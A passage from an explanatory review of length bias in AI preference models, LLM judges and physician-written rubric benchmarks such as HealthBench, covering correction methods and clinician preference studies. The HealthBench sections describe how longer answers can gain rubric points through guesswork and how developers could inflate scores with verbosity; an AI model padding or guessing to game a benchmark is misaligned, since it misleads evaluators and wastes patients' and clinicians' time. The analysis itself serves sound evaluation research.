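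The more serious problem is that the margin applies to the average over all questions. Suppose the best answer is longer than its rivals for half the questions. A model could lose almost ten points of accuracy on that half and stay within the margin if its accuracy on the other half didn't change. The loss could be larger if accuracy on the other half rose. The invented correction at the start would pass easily because its overall agreement rises, even though agreement falls by 17 percentage points where the longer answer is better. The RewardBench 2 results aren't split by whether the better answer was longer, so they can't rule out a smaller shift of the same kind.

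### Picking the best of 64

The best-of-N test is closer to how developers use preference models. On mathematics, the average share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa. The other four models changed by at most 0.2 points in either direction.

The projection had little to correct in those four because their scores had almost no correlation with length (between −0.02 and +0.03) among 64 solutions to the same problem. The heavy penalty on verbose rewrites therefore hardly shows up among ordinary solutions from a single language model. It may matter mainly when one answer is far longer than the others, which could happen when a thorough medical answer is compared with a quick one.

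On everyday instructions, the projection improved the picks of four models. DeBERTa, which had the strongest length bias, gained the most. The AllenAI model got worse, and its corrected picks won only 46.2% of comparisons, even though the correlation between score and length within each prompt had moved closer to zero. The direction that the researchers removed for everyday prompts may also carry credit for useful content. The win rates are uncertain because they rest on automatic judgements adjusted for length, not on trusted labels.

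The local regression did worse in the same tests. The AllenAI and Skywork Qwen 8B models' picks for everyday instructions won 48.7% and 48.2% of comparisons, both significantly below half, and the AllenAI model's correct picks in mathematics fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. After the regression, four of the five models favoured shorter answers to everyday prompts, but all five favoured longer solutions in mathematics. One likely reason for the mathematics result is that harder problems get longer, lower-scoring solutions. A curve fitted across all problems would then slope downwards, and subtracting it would raise the scores of longer solutions relative to shorter ones for the same problem.

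Lamparth and colleagues count the regression's two results below one half, and the AllenAI model's result with the projection, as failures under best-of-N selection. They can't identify the kind of failure because the tests didn't measure other features, such as confidence or flattery, that the corrected scores may have rewarded instead.

### From accuracy to trained behaviour

Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on how much higher it scores. On RewardBench 2, the projection reduced the AllenAI model's average lead for chosen answers over rejected ones from 2.81 points to 2.49. If every lead shrank by the same proportion, accuracy would not change, but reinforcement learning would behave as if the penalty for moving away from the starting model had risen by about 13%. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the spread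 of scores before and after a correction, as well as accuracy.

They also describe an experiment in which other researchers trained ten preference models with varying amounts of label noise, then optimised answers against each one. Accuracy on RewardBench predicted the quality of the results fairly well for best-of-N selection (a rank correlation of 0.75) and less well for PPO (0.61). Benchmark accuracy is useful evidence about a preference model, but two models with similar accuracy can still lead to quite different policy models.

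Shinoda and colleagues found an even weaker link between a preference model's benchmark score and the performance of a model trained on its labels. A preference model with 70 billion parameters scored 96.6% on RewardBench, ten points above FsfairX. But Llama 3 won about half of its comparisons with GPT-4 whether it was trained on the first model's labels or on FsfairX's (49.6% and 49.7%).

Their results for GRM show how hard it can be to tell whether a correction helped. Llama 3's answers averaged 1,968 characters before preference training, 2,193 after training on GRM's labels, and 1,571 after training on labels adjusted with a fixed length penalty. The penalty lowered the win rate from 47.5% to 40.2% but raised the length-controlled win rate from 37.5% to 44.5%. The plain rate includes any bias the judge has towards length, and the length-controlled rate can remove credit for useful content,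 so neither is enough to show whether the penalty helped. Ratings on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that an LLM judge marks out of 10, fell from 7.45 to 7.29. Shinoda and colleagues suspect that the penalty was stronger than it needed to be, and the fact that answers became shorter than the original model's supports this.

Other researchers test whether the policy model keeps its knowledge and reasoning skills after training. Li and colleagues report no loss on several knowledge and reasoning benchmarks after training with their corrected preference model. The uncorrected preference model's scores had a correlation of 0.53 with length.

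The effect of length correction can depend on the question format, though. In the length-penalty experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, described earlier, the strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while multiple-choice accuracy held steady. Results varied widely between the four training runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The drop is relevant to medicine and law because patients and clients ask open-ended questions.

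### Adding filler and cutting content

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) directly tested whether five LLM judges can tell padding from needed content. Each judge was tested on answers with added filler, which shouldn't help them, and answers with content cut, which should hurt them. LLM judges aren't trained preference models, so the results don't carry over directly.

For the filler test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 short answers (64 words on average) and expanded versions (178 words) that were meant to add elaboration but no new facts. A judge without length bias should call these pairs ties. The score is the share of pairs where the judge chose the longer answer minus the share where it chose the shorter one, so a judge that always chooses the longer answer would score +1. For the other test, Soumik took 25 thorough answers of about 485 words and cut each one off at the end of a sentence,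 leaving about 40% of its length. The judge should choose the complete answer over the shortened one.

Soumik also tried several prompts to make judges more reliable. The best one overall had the judge reason step by step and score five criteria, including completeness. The judge did this twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and a disagreement between the two runs counted as a tie. Each cell in the table gives the result with a plain prompt, then with this one. The last column shows agreement with human choices on 400 general comparisons.

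| LLM judge | Preference for the longer answer | Picks the complete answer | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 → +0.32 | 100% → 88% | 66.0% → 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 → +0.14 | 100% → 100% | 58.0% → 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 → +0.28 | 96% → 96% | 65.0% → 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 → +0.56 | 88% → 100% | 65.0% → 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 → +0.36 | 100% → 96% | 63.5% → 71.0% |

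With the plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o came closest to the ideal, giving no extra credit for filler and almost always choosing the complete answer. The other three also chose the complete answer, but they favoured the longer answer in the filler test too. Length may therefore partly explain their success, since the complete answer was longer in all 25 pairs.

The stronger prompt raised agreement with people by 4.5 to 11.5 points for Claude, Llama and Gemini Flash, but it also made all three more favourable to the longer answer in the filler test. The prompt was a general remedy for several biases, not a correction for length, but here again overall agreement improved while one kind of error grew. Soumik suggests that a more elaborate prompt may lead the judge to rate the longer answer as more thorough. The completeness criterion could well encourage that.

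The tests are small, so a change of 0.12 in the filler score is a net shift of only six pairs. In 16 of the 50 filler pairs, the "expanded" version was shorter than the original. Soumik scored every pair by actual length, so in those pairs the longer answer wasn't the one with the intended filler. The cuts are also crude, because removing more than half of an answer is far easier to notice than removing one warning from the middle. Soumik ran the experiments between April and June 2025, so current judges may behave differently.

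Still, the paired design would suit preference models. Adding filler to an answer should leave its score unchanged, and removing a needed fact should lower the score. A correction that passed only the first test would be suspect. In medicine or law, experts would have to decide what counts as filler and which facts are needed.

### Beyond checkable answers

Fein and colleagues say that most of their study is limited to tasks with verifiable answers, and that trade-offs between length and correctness are harder to measure in open-ended writing. Their best-of-N test on everyday instructions includes tasks without verifiable answers, but only an automatic judge evaluated the responses.

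School mathematics suits this research because a solution can often be much shorter and still be fully correct. The final answer determines which solution is right, so researchers can vary the length without changing the label. Medical answers can rarely be shortened this way, because leaving out a needed warning makes the answer worse. A preference model could therefore pass the mathematics test and still undervalue the warning. The legal comparisons discussed below include some of the same preference models, but the labels depend on legal knowledge instead of a final number.

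## What do clinicians' own choices and ratings reward?

Clinicians tend to choose the longer of two answers to a medical question, although the effect varies widely between studies and is sometimes absent. They mostly choose answers that they also rate as more accurate and more complete. They may still favour length itself, but testing this would require showing them the same answer with and without padding, which none of the studies below did. No published study appears to compare a preference model's choices with clinicians' choices before and after the model is corrected for length.

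### Choices and safety ratings from the same clinicians

The largest collection of clinicians' choices comes from MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation), a platform where clinicians compare answers from language models without knowing which model wrote which. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 of these choices by more than 736 clinicians. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including accuracy and harmlessness. A rating of −1 or −2 counts as a failure, meaning the answer could mislead or harm.

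The winning answers were systematically longer than the losing ones, which the researchers call a verbosity bias. They don't report the size of this effect separately. Their main argument is that clinicians' choices are a poor guide to whether an answer is safe.

The best evidence on this comes from 5,168 comparisons in which the same clinician chose between two answers and rated both. The table rearranges the published rates to separate ties from contradictions.

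| Criterion | Chosen answer rated higher | Both rated the same | Chosen answer rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

When the two answers' harmlessness ratings differed, clinicians chose the higher-rated answer 93% of the time. For accuracy, the figure was 97%. Elhassan and colleagues add the last two columns together and conclude that 46% of choices carry no positive signal about harmlessness, but nearly all of these are ties, where both answers had the same harmlessness rating. If both answers are safe, the clinician has to choose on other grounds, which is reasonable.

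This close agreement doesn't fit well with the paper's title. It may be somewhat inflated, since a clinician who has just picked an answer may rate it generously. In 19.8% of comparisons, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the available safety criteria, so clinicians must have chosen it for some other reason.

### Is completeness a surface feature?

To find out what else mattered, Elhassan and colleagues tried to predict the choices from different groups of features. They measured the fit with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is zero when the features don't help and approaches one as the predictions become perfect.

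| Features used to predict the choice | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Ratings of accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 |
| Length, and ratings of clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
| Refusals and advice to escalate care | 0.0002 |
| All of these | 0.731 |

They call the second group "surface" features and conclude that these explain slightly more of clinicians' preferences than safety does. Length and formatting are surface features, but completeness is an odd one to include. Suppose two answers give the same correct dose of ibuprofen and only one warns about stomach ulcers. A clinician may rate both as accurate and the second as more complete. If she then chooses the second because of the warning, the analysis attributes her choice to a surface feature.

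MOOVE's criteria support this reading. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) built an automatic judge around these criteria. Its instructions define a clear and complete answer as one with "no material omission".

The groups also overlap heavily. Adding the surface features to the safety ratings raises the fit by about 0.18, and adding the safety ratings to the surface features raises it by about 0.14. The remaining 0.41 or so could come from either group, because clinicians tend to rate the same answers as accurate, clear and complete. With that much overlap, the difference of 0.037 between the groups means very little. The surface group has a larger share in some specialties, such as urology (66%), but the same objection applies there.

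A more useful measure from the MOOVE data would be how often the longer answer won among pairs that a clinician rated equally on accuracy, harmlessness, clarity and completeness. Elhassan and colleagues don't report this figure. A result well above half would suggest that clinicians reward length for its own sake, although a five-point scale can miss small differences in content.

### Rankings built from different cases

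Elhassan and colleagues also compare whole language models, but this evidence is weaker. The model that clinicians preferred most, GPT-OSS 120B, had the highest rate of harmlessness failures (18.0%). The researchers contrast it with a "more conservative" model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a rate of 7.2%. But Gemini 2.5 Flash came second in the preference ranking, and the third-ranked model had the lowest failure rate (5.0%).

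Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. One plot shows a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, but the values listed for the twelve models give a correlation of about −0.06, which is almost none. The text says that some highly preferred models have negative average harmlessness scores, but the lowest average for any model is +0.58.

The models weren't all tested on the same cases either. Five also had to read electrocardiogram images, which proved very hard. Those five had accuracy failure rates between 26% and 42%, while the other seven had rates of at most 18.4%. GPT-4o, which came last in the preference ranking, failed on 53% of the image tasks. The researchers acknowledge that differences between models may partly reflect the cases they received.

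Longer answers failed on harmlessness 49.7% of the time and shorter ones 22.6%. If this result held up, it would be strong evidence against clinicians' judgement, because they would be favouring the more dangerous kind of answer. However, both rates are higher than the worst rate listed for any single model, which is hard to explain if they count the same ratings. Longer answers may also have been written for harder cases. Comparisons within pairs are more trustworthy because both answers share the same clinician, case and question.

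### When researchers account for length

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar site, *MedArena*, where clinicians enter their own questions and choose between answers from two randomly selected models. In 1,571 choices, the preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, about 15% more than the others' median of 3,804.

The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model with a strength for each language model and terms for length, bold text, lists, headings and citations. The length coefficient was 0.118 (95% interval −0.073 to 0.322). If two equally strong models gave answers that differed in length by one standard deviation, the longer answer would win 53% of the time (95% interval 48% to 58%).

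Wu and colleagues conclude that length doesn't meaningfully contribute to clinicians' view of quality. The data rule out a large effect, but they fit a modest effect just as well as no effect. Bold text had a clearer effect, at 65% by the same calculation. The strength terms also make the effect of length harder to isolate. If a model regularly writes longer answers with more useful detail, its strength term absorbs the effect of both, leaving little for the length term to explain.

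Only 153 of the choices came with a written reason. About a third of those reasons mentioned depth and detail, and fewer mentioned accuracy. For questions about communicating with patients, most reasons were about clarity.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) took questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool, and had 149 physicians compare answers from OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Specialists judged answers to questions from their own field. OpenEvidence came first on all five criteria. OpenEvidence also sent out the surveys, and about half of the physicians had accounts with it.

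The researchers split the results by which answer was longer. Every system won more often than it lost on both accuracy and completeness when its answer was longer. That is expected for completeness, but less so for accuracy, since a short answer can be just as accurate as a long one. The split doesn't show whether the longer answers contained fewer mistakes or their thoroughness made physicians more inclined to call them accurate.

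GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons and came last on every criterion in the main analysis, so the length of its answers may partly explain its low ratings. Ratings of source quality were the least sensitive to length, which suggests that the physicians didn't simply prefer the longer answer on every criterion.

LLM judges show a clear length effect on the same set of questions. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, even after controlling for which model wrote it. No comparable figure exists for the physicians, so we can't say which group responds more strongly to length. Feng and colleagues found that LLM judges generally reported more extreme wins and losses than the physicians did.

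### Surgeons and family doctors

A much smaller study, *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026), found a sharp difference between two groups of doctors. The researchers trained a language model to advise on the care of hospital patients. Two orthopaedic surgeons compared its answers on spine cases with answers from another model, and two family doctors did the same for obesity cases.

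CLR-voyance's answers averaged about 8,300 characters in the main test, compared with 3,000 for GPT-5. The surgeons preferred CLR-voyance to GPT-5 in 85.6% of comparisons, but the family doctors preferred it in 48.0%. The surgeons also preferred it more often than the family doctors did in comparisons with HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model (94.2% against 82.2%), and with Qwen3-8B, the model it was trained from (89.5% against 62.7%). These win rates don't isolate the effect of length, because the answers also differed in content.

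The clinicians' comments help explain the gap. The surgeons wanted exhaustive lists, and one wrote that "missing something is medical negligence". The family doctors wanted the answer first and objected to long lists of tests, because tests use up limited resources. The extra tests are real recommendations, not padding, but the two groups disagreed about whether a good answer should include them.

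Each group had only two doctors and the cases differed, so this difference could reflect the four individuals more than their specialties. It is still a problem for any correction, because marking down exhaustive answers would probably move a preference model away from these surgeons' judgements but might move it closer to the family doctors'.

### Chatbots against physicians

Older research compares chatbots with physicians. In a 2023 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Ayers and colleagues examined replies to patients' questions on a public online forum. Evaluators rated 78.5% of ChatGPT's replies as good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians' replies, according to the review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*.

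A gap this large is weak evidence about the effect of length, because the two kinds of reply differ in many ways. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated the comparison with members of the public and coded what the replies contained. The chatbot's replies had more medical information, emotional support and encouragement to follow up. This content makes replies longer, and much of it is useful to a patient.

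Longer replies don't always get higher ratings, though. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of questions about medicines, the chatbot's answers had a median of 186 words and the physicians' answers 77, yet the three evaluators rated the physicians' answers higher for information quality. The comparison wasn't really blind, because the evaluators recognised the chatbot's answers almost every time and may have marked them down for coming from a chatbot.

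Two studies examined the link between length and ratings separately for AI and clinicians. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), a study of diabetes counselling, three raters scored each answer. An extra 100 words in a chatbot's answer was associated with a rise of 0.07 points in overall quality (95% interval −0.06 to 0.21). The estimate for clinicians' answers was slightly negative, and no rating had a statistically significant link with length. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, satisfaction rose with the length of clinicians' replies, which averaged only 254 characters, but not significantly with the length of AI replies, which averaged 1,471. That would fit a benefit that levels off once a reply is long enough.

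Doctors' edits may reveal more than their choices between finished answers, because editing lets them keep the useful parts of a long answer and delete the rest. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors could edit answers that a language model had written for patients. They changed only 34 of 144 answers, typically shortening them by about a quarter, from 356 to 264 characters. They may have left the others alone because they were satisfied, or because accepting a draft is easier than improving it.

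### Physician scores without a control for length

Some of the largest collections of physicians' judgements do not control for length. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 answers to health conversations. Other physicians had written some of these answers, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than the physicians' answers on every criterion, including accuracy and completeness. OpenAI does not report the answers' lengths, so we can't tell whether length affected the ratings.

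In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) assembled GRAND-ROUNDS, a dataset of 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to 5,250 answers. The answers came from 160 clinicians and nine AI models across seven earlier studies. The physicians mostly used fixed scales, such as a 19-point rubric for diagnostic reasoning. Buckley and colleagues didn't adjust the scores for length, but they suggest others could use the data to study whether LLM judges prefer longer answers.

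They also trained an automatic grader, PrecepTron, on a small number of these scores. Counting scores within 10% of the scale as agreement, its agreement with physicians on the 19-point rubric rose from 46% to 61%, while two physicians agreed 67% of the time. To check whether PrecepTron had simply learned to reward the style of AI writing, they trained a version for this task without any AI-written answers, and found no sign that it had. A similar check for length would be easy to add.

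Buckley and colleagues say that PrecepTron inherits the preferences and biases of the physicians it learns from. If those physicians give extra points for padding, a grader that matches them perfectly will too.

### The nearest thing to a direct test

A direct test would run the before-and-after check described earlier on pairs of medical answers that clinicians have already compared, using the clinicians' choices as the trusted labels. No published study appears to have done this.

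Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues come closest, though they used an LLM judge instead of a trained preference model. They checked the judge on 576 MOOVE pairs where every clinician who reviewed the pair had agreed. It matched the clinicians' verdict 76.4% of the time, or 86.1% when both picked a winner. They then used the judge to compare new answers from several medical models with answers from the general models those were built on. The medical models' answers were longer, so the researchers also looked at the questions where both answers were similar in length.

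| Medical model trained from | Length of its answers relative to the original's | Win rate, all questions | Win rate, similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 1.20 | 89.1% | 85.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.27 | 73.1% | 69.8% |
| EuroLLM-22B | 2.37 | 59.0% | 45.5% |
| Apertus-8B | 2.44 | 75.3% | 59.5% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 2.55 | 82.3% | 74.0% |

The three models that wrote more than twice as much lost 8 to 16 points when only answers of similar length were compared. So a judge can agree well with clinicians and still give much better results to longer answers. The similar-length comparisons cover only 42 to 50 questions per model, and those questions may be unusual. More importantly, no clinician compared these new answers, so we don't know whether clinicians would have shown the same drop or whether the judge has a separate bias.

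Clinicians' disagreements also limit what a direct test could show. At least two clinicians reviewed 1,325 of the MOOVE pairs, and they were unanimous on only 576. Over all 1,325 pairs, a clinician's verdict matched the most common verdict of the others 58.0% of the time, with "equal" as a third option. The LLM judge's rate was slightly higher, at 61.6%. Using only unanimous pairs gives more reliable labels but removes the close decisions, where a small preference for length would be most likely to change the outcome.

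### A target, with some exceptions

Clinicians' choices are a reasonable target for a corrected preference model, and a much better one than zero correlation between length and score. When clinicians prefer a longer answer, they usually rate it at least as accurate and safe as the shorter one, and can often point to the detail they wanted. If a correction makes a model disagree with clinicians more often, it needs a good explanation.

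The explanation might sometimes be that the clinicians were wrong. As a partial remedy, Elhassan and colleagues propose reversing a choice when the same clinician rated the chosen answer as less accurate or less harmless than the other. This happened so rarely that the remedy would change at most about 6% of the labels. It would also leave the tied pairs unchanged, and a preference for padding could easily go undetected there because the safety ratings would not contradict it.

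Soumik's two tests could settle much of this if they were run on physicians instead of LLM judges. One test adds filler to answers, and the other cuts content. If physicians prefer the answers with filler, they have a length bias that a correction should remove. If they are indifferent to filler but mark down answers that lack a needed warning, they prefer longer answers because those contain needed content.

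Even then, there may be no single right strength for the correction. The surgeons and family doctors in Nagar and colleagues' study wanted different amounts of detail, so a preference model trained on both groups' choices would learn an average that might suit neither.

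## Why do longer answers score higher on physicians' rubrics?

A rubric gives an answer points for each item on a physician's list, and a longer answer has room for more of those items. Padding should earn nothing, so the link between length and score comes mainly from content. On HealthBench, a large medical benchmark of this kind, OpenAI now deducts points for every character above a reference length, which can move a model from first place to last. OpenAI set the size of the deduction by asking models to write more or less, which changes the content of their answers as well as the length. No physicians appear to have judged whether the adjusted rankings are better than the unadjusted ones.

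### How a rubric turns an answer into a score

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health, and the model under test writes the next answer in each. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a similar Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for these conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something a good answer should do and negative for a mistake. A second language model, originally GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The Korean company NAVER gives the scoring rule in its *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026):

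score = total weight of all criteria met / total weight of the positive criteria

Mistakes lower the score because their negative weights count in the numerator but not in the denominator. The final score is the average over all conversations, on a scale from 0 to 100.

HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 conversations that are difficult even for strong models. HealthBench Consensus keeps only 34 general criteria that physicians agreed on. HealthBench Professional is a separate set of 525 conversations that physicians wrote while testing an assistant for clinicians, and about a third of them are attempts to make the assistant fail.

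Suppose the rubric for the question about ibuprofen and back pain gives 7 points for a correct dose, 5 for warning about stomach ulcers, 5 for warning about late pregnancy, and 3 for advice on when to see a doctor. It deducts 6 points if the answer recommends taking naproxen, a similar drug, at the same time.

| Answer | Words | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose and ulcer warning | 60 | 12 of 20 | 60 |
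| The same, with padding | 150 | 12 of 20 | 60 |
| All four items | 150 | 20 of 20 | 100 |
| All four items and the naproxen advice | 170 | 14 of 20 | 70 |

If the grader makes no mistakes, padding doesn't change the score, so a rubric has no length bias in the strict sense. But an answer can only get from 60 to 100 by including two more items, which takes more words.

Longer answers also gain from guesswork. The model doesn't have access to the physicians' list of criteria, but mentioning more things makes it more likely that some of them will count. Suppose an extra sentence has a 10% chance of meeting a 5-point criterion that the answer would otherwise miss, and a 2% chance of recommending naproxen. On average, it adds 2.5 to the score and takes off 0.6, so including it raises the expected score. In the remaining cases it doesn't affect the score, even if it wastes the reader's time.

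### What the length adjustment takes away

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, gives the reasons for adjusting. Longer answers may be better when they add valuable information, but they also have more chances to meet positive criteria, and needless length makes them less useful to patients and clinicians. Developers could also use long answers to raise scores without making a model any better. OpenAI therefore reports

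adjusted score = score − k × (length − 2,000) / 500

where length is the number of characters in the final answer. The deduction k is 2.99 points on HealthBench, 3.92 on HealthBench Hard, 1.47 on HealthBench Professional and 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus. An answer of exactly 2,000 characters, or a little over 300 words, keeps its score, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate.

GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 on HealthBench with answers that averaged 4,222 characters, which is 2,222 above the reference length, or 4.44 blocks of 500 characters. Deducting 2.99 points per block lowers the score by 13.3 points, to 50.9.

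| Model | Average length (characters) | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.1 falls from first place to last after the length deduction, while the other four models keep their order. Its position depends on the size of the deduction. A deduction above about 0.42 points per 500 characters puts GPT-5 ahead of GPT-5.1, and one above about 2.2 puts GPT-5.1 last. At 1.47, the rate for HealthBench Professional, it would come third.

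### What the deduction measures

To find these rates, OpenAI ran several of its own models at different verbosity settings and fitted a straight line to the results. The deduction is therefore the average number of points a model gains by writing 500 more characters. Subtracting it makes a typical model score about the same whether it writes briefly or at length.

Adjusting scores for length has a weakness, because a model with a higher verbosity setting may add a warning, an alternative diagnosis or a reason for its advice as well as padding. An accurate grader gives no points for padding, so the gain must come largely from text that meets the physicians' criteria. The adjustment therefore deducts points for taking up the reader's time, at the rate that extra text earns them on average, rather than removing length bias in the strict sense.

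The length penalty for adding one item that physicians asked for is small. In the earlier ibuprofen example, overcorrection put a 150-word answer with three needed items below a 60-word answer with two. On a rubric with four equally weighted items, the third item adds 25 points, while the 90 extra words subtract only about 3 points at the HealthBench rate, so the more complete answer still scores much higher.

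The length penalty makes guessing less attractive, but a guess can still raise the expected score. On HealthBench, the penalty for a 120-character sentence is about 0.7 points. If a rubric has 11 equally weighted positive criteria, each is worth about 9 points, so adding the sentence raises the expected score if it has more than about an 8% chance of meeting a criterion that the answer would otherwise miss.

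These figures also suggest that most of the text that models add on request meets no criterion. An extra 500 characters, or roughly 80 words, raises the score by only 3 points on average, about a third of one such criterion. Some of the text that meets no criterion is probably padding, but some may be useful advice that the physicians didn't list, and the adjustment penalizes both at the same rate.

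OpenAI's argument about the reader's time is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how many points to deduct for 500 characters. The verbosity experiments measure how much rubric scores rise with extra text, so they can't show how much completeness a physician would give up for a shorter answer.

### Why the deduction on Consensus is so small

The rate on HealthBench Consensus is about a fifteenth of the rate on HealthBench. Perhaps the criteria physicians agreed on cover essentials that fit in a short answer, such as telling someone with chest pain to seek emergency care. But scores on Consensus are also close to 100, so writing more can't raise them much.

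The table roughly accounts for this ceiling by dividing each deduction by the points that models still miss, based on the average unadjusted score of the five GPT-5 models.

| Benchmark | Deduction per 500 characters | Average score | Points still missing | Deduction as a share of missing points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 60.4 | 39.6 | 7.6% |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 37.2 | 62.8 | 6.2% |
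| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 95.7 | 4.3 | 4.7% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 51.6 | 48.4 | 3.0% |

By this measure, Consensus is no longer unusual, so the ceiling could explain most of the difference. The calculation assumes that longer answers can recover the missing points equally easily on all four benchmarks, which may be wrong. The explanations are also connected, since scores may be near the ceiling because the essentials are short. Varying the length of answers from a weaker model that still misses many of the essentials would help to separate the explanations. If its Consensus score rose steeply with length, that would mean even the agreed essentials need longer answers.

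### Longer answers from the same model and from different models

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar verbosity experiment on Med Evidence Bench, a Chinese benchmark from November 2026. The benchmark has 1,217 open-ended cases with physician-written criteria. Of these, 852 are short scenarios with an explicit question and 365 are built from real laboratory reports. The score is the share of available points that a model earns. A model earns no points for a case if its answer contains one of the listed safety-critical errors, so a longer answer risks losing more points than it would on HealthBench.

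The researchers asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max for concise, ordinary or detailed answers to 406 of these cases. DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 506 to 1,905 characters and Qwen's from about 824 to 2,519. Scores rose with length for both models, by 0.058 per 1,000 characters on a scale from 0 to 1. That equals 2.9 points per 500 characters on HealthBench's scale, almost the same as OpenAI's 2.99. The match may be a coincidence, since a Chinese character usually carries more meaning than a letter of English.

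Zhao, Yang and colleagues say that their slope mixes the effects of length and content. Some of their criteria show why. In the laboratory cases, an answer had to state the relevant medical rule and name a source for it, although the prompt asked only for an interpretation, so a correct but brief answer could lose points for leaving out the source. Models earned 16.5% of the points available for matching evidence in this way and 36.6% of those for applying it to the patient.

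Adjusting all ten models' scores for length hardly changed their ranking. The order stayed the same on the laboratory cases, and the rank correlation between the unadjusted and adjusted scores was 0.93 on the short scenarios. The clinical AI tool OpenEvidence dropped from 0.447 to 0.424 on the laboratory cases but remained first. On the short scenarios, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro dropped from 0.453 to 0.407 and lost second place to Kimi-K3, which rose from 0.442 to 0.456.

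The ranking was stable partly because the models' scores differed more than their length adjustments did. Baichuan-M4, a medical model, led the short scenarios with 0.658 both before and after adjustment, so its answers were about as long as the reference. Doubao's answers were roughly 800 characters longer, yet it scored 0.2 lower. Writing more raised the scores of the two models in the verbosity experiment, but unusually long answers don't explain the best model's lead.

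OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) shows the same difference between models. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 2,894 characters and GPT-5.6 Luna's 2,920, but their unadjusted scores were 56.6 and 46.8, a gap that length can't explain. On HealthBench, Sol scored higher than the older GPT-5.5 Instant (52.1 against 50.9) with answers about 400 characters shorter. GPT-5.1 had the longest answers and the highest unadjusted score of the five models on HealthBench. It also had the longest answers on HealthBench Professional, but the lowest score.

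Length is therefore a reasonable proxy for coverage when one model answers the same question at different lengths, but a poor one when comparing different models. The adjustment applies a slope measured within one model to comparisons between models. It predicts what a long-winded model would score for a shorter answer that nobody has graded, and adds points to a brief model's score for text it never wrote. Sol's HealthBench answers averaged 1,514 characters, so the adjustment raised its score from 52.1 to 55.0. Sol might have earned those 2.9 points by writing more, but models probably differ in how much useful content they add when they write longer answers.

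### When the shortest answers score worst

The shortest answers are also the most likely to leave out something needed. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, found this on HealthBench Professional. MDIA is a system from the company TietAI that passes each question through several language-model steps, including specialist reasoning, writing and a final check. Answers under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47, those between 2,000 and 3,000 averaged 0.68, and those between 4,000 and 5,000 averaged 0.71. The researchers say that the shortest answers omitted facts the rubrics required, and that above 5,000 characters the deduction for length outweighed the gain.

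These averages come from answers to different questions, so they don't show what would happen if the short answers were longer. A deliberately misleading question may call for a brief refusal and also be hard to answer well. Some short answers may also have been technical failures, since 20 of the 525 answers in one run were empty.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco then changed length directly by telling the system to keep answers under 3,000 characters. It was to cut introductions and filler, but never doses, thresholds, time windows or warning signs. The average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and the score from OpenAI's grader, GPT-5.4, rose from 61.7 to 62.7.

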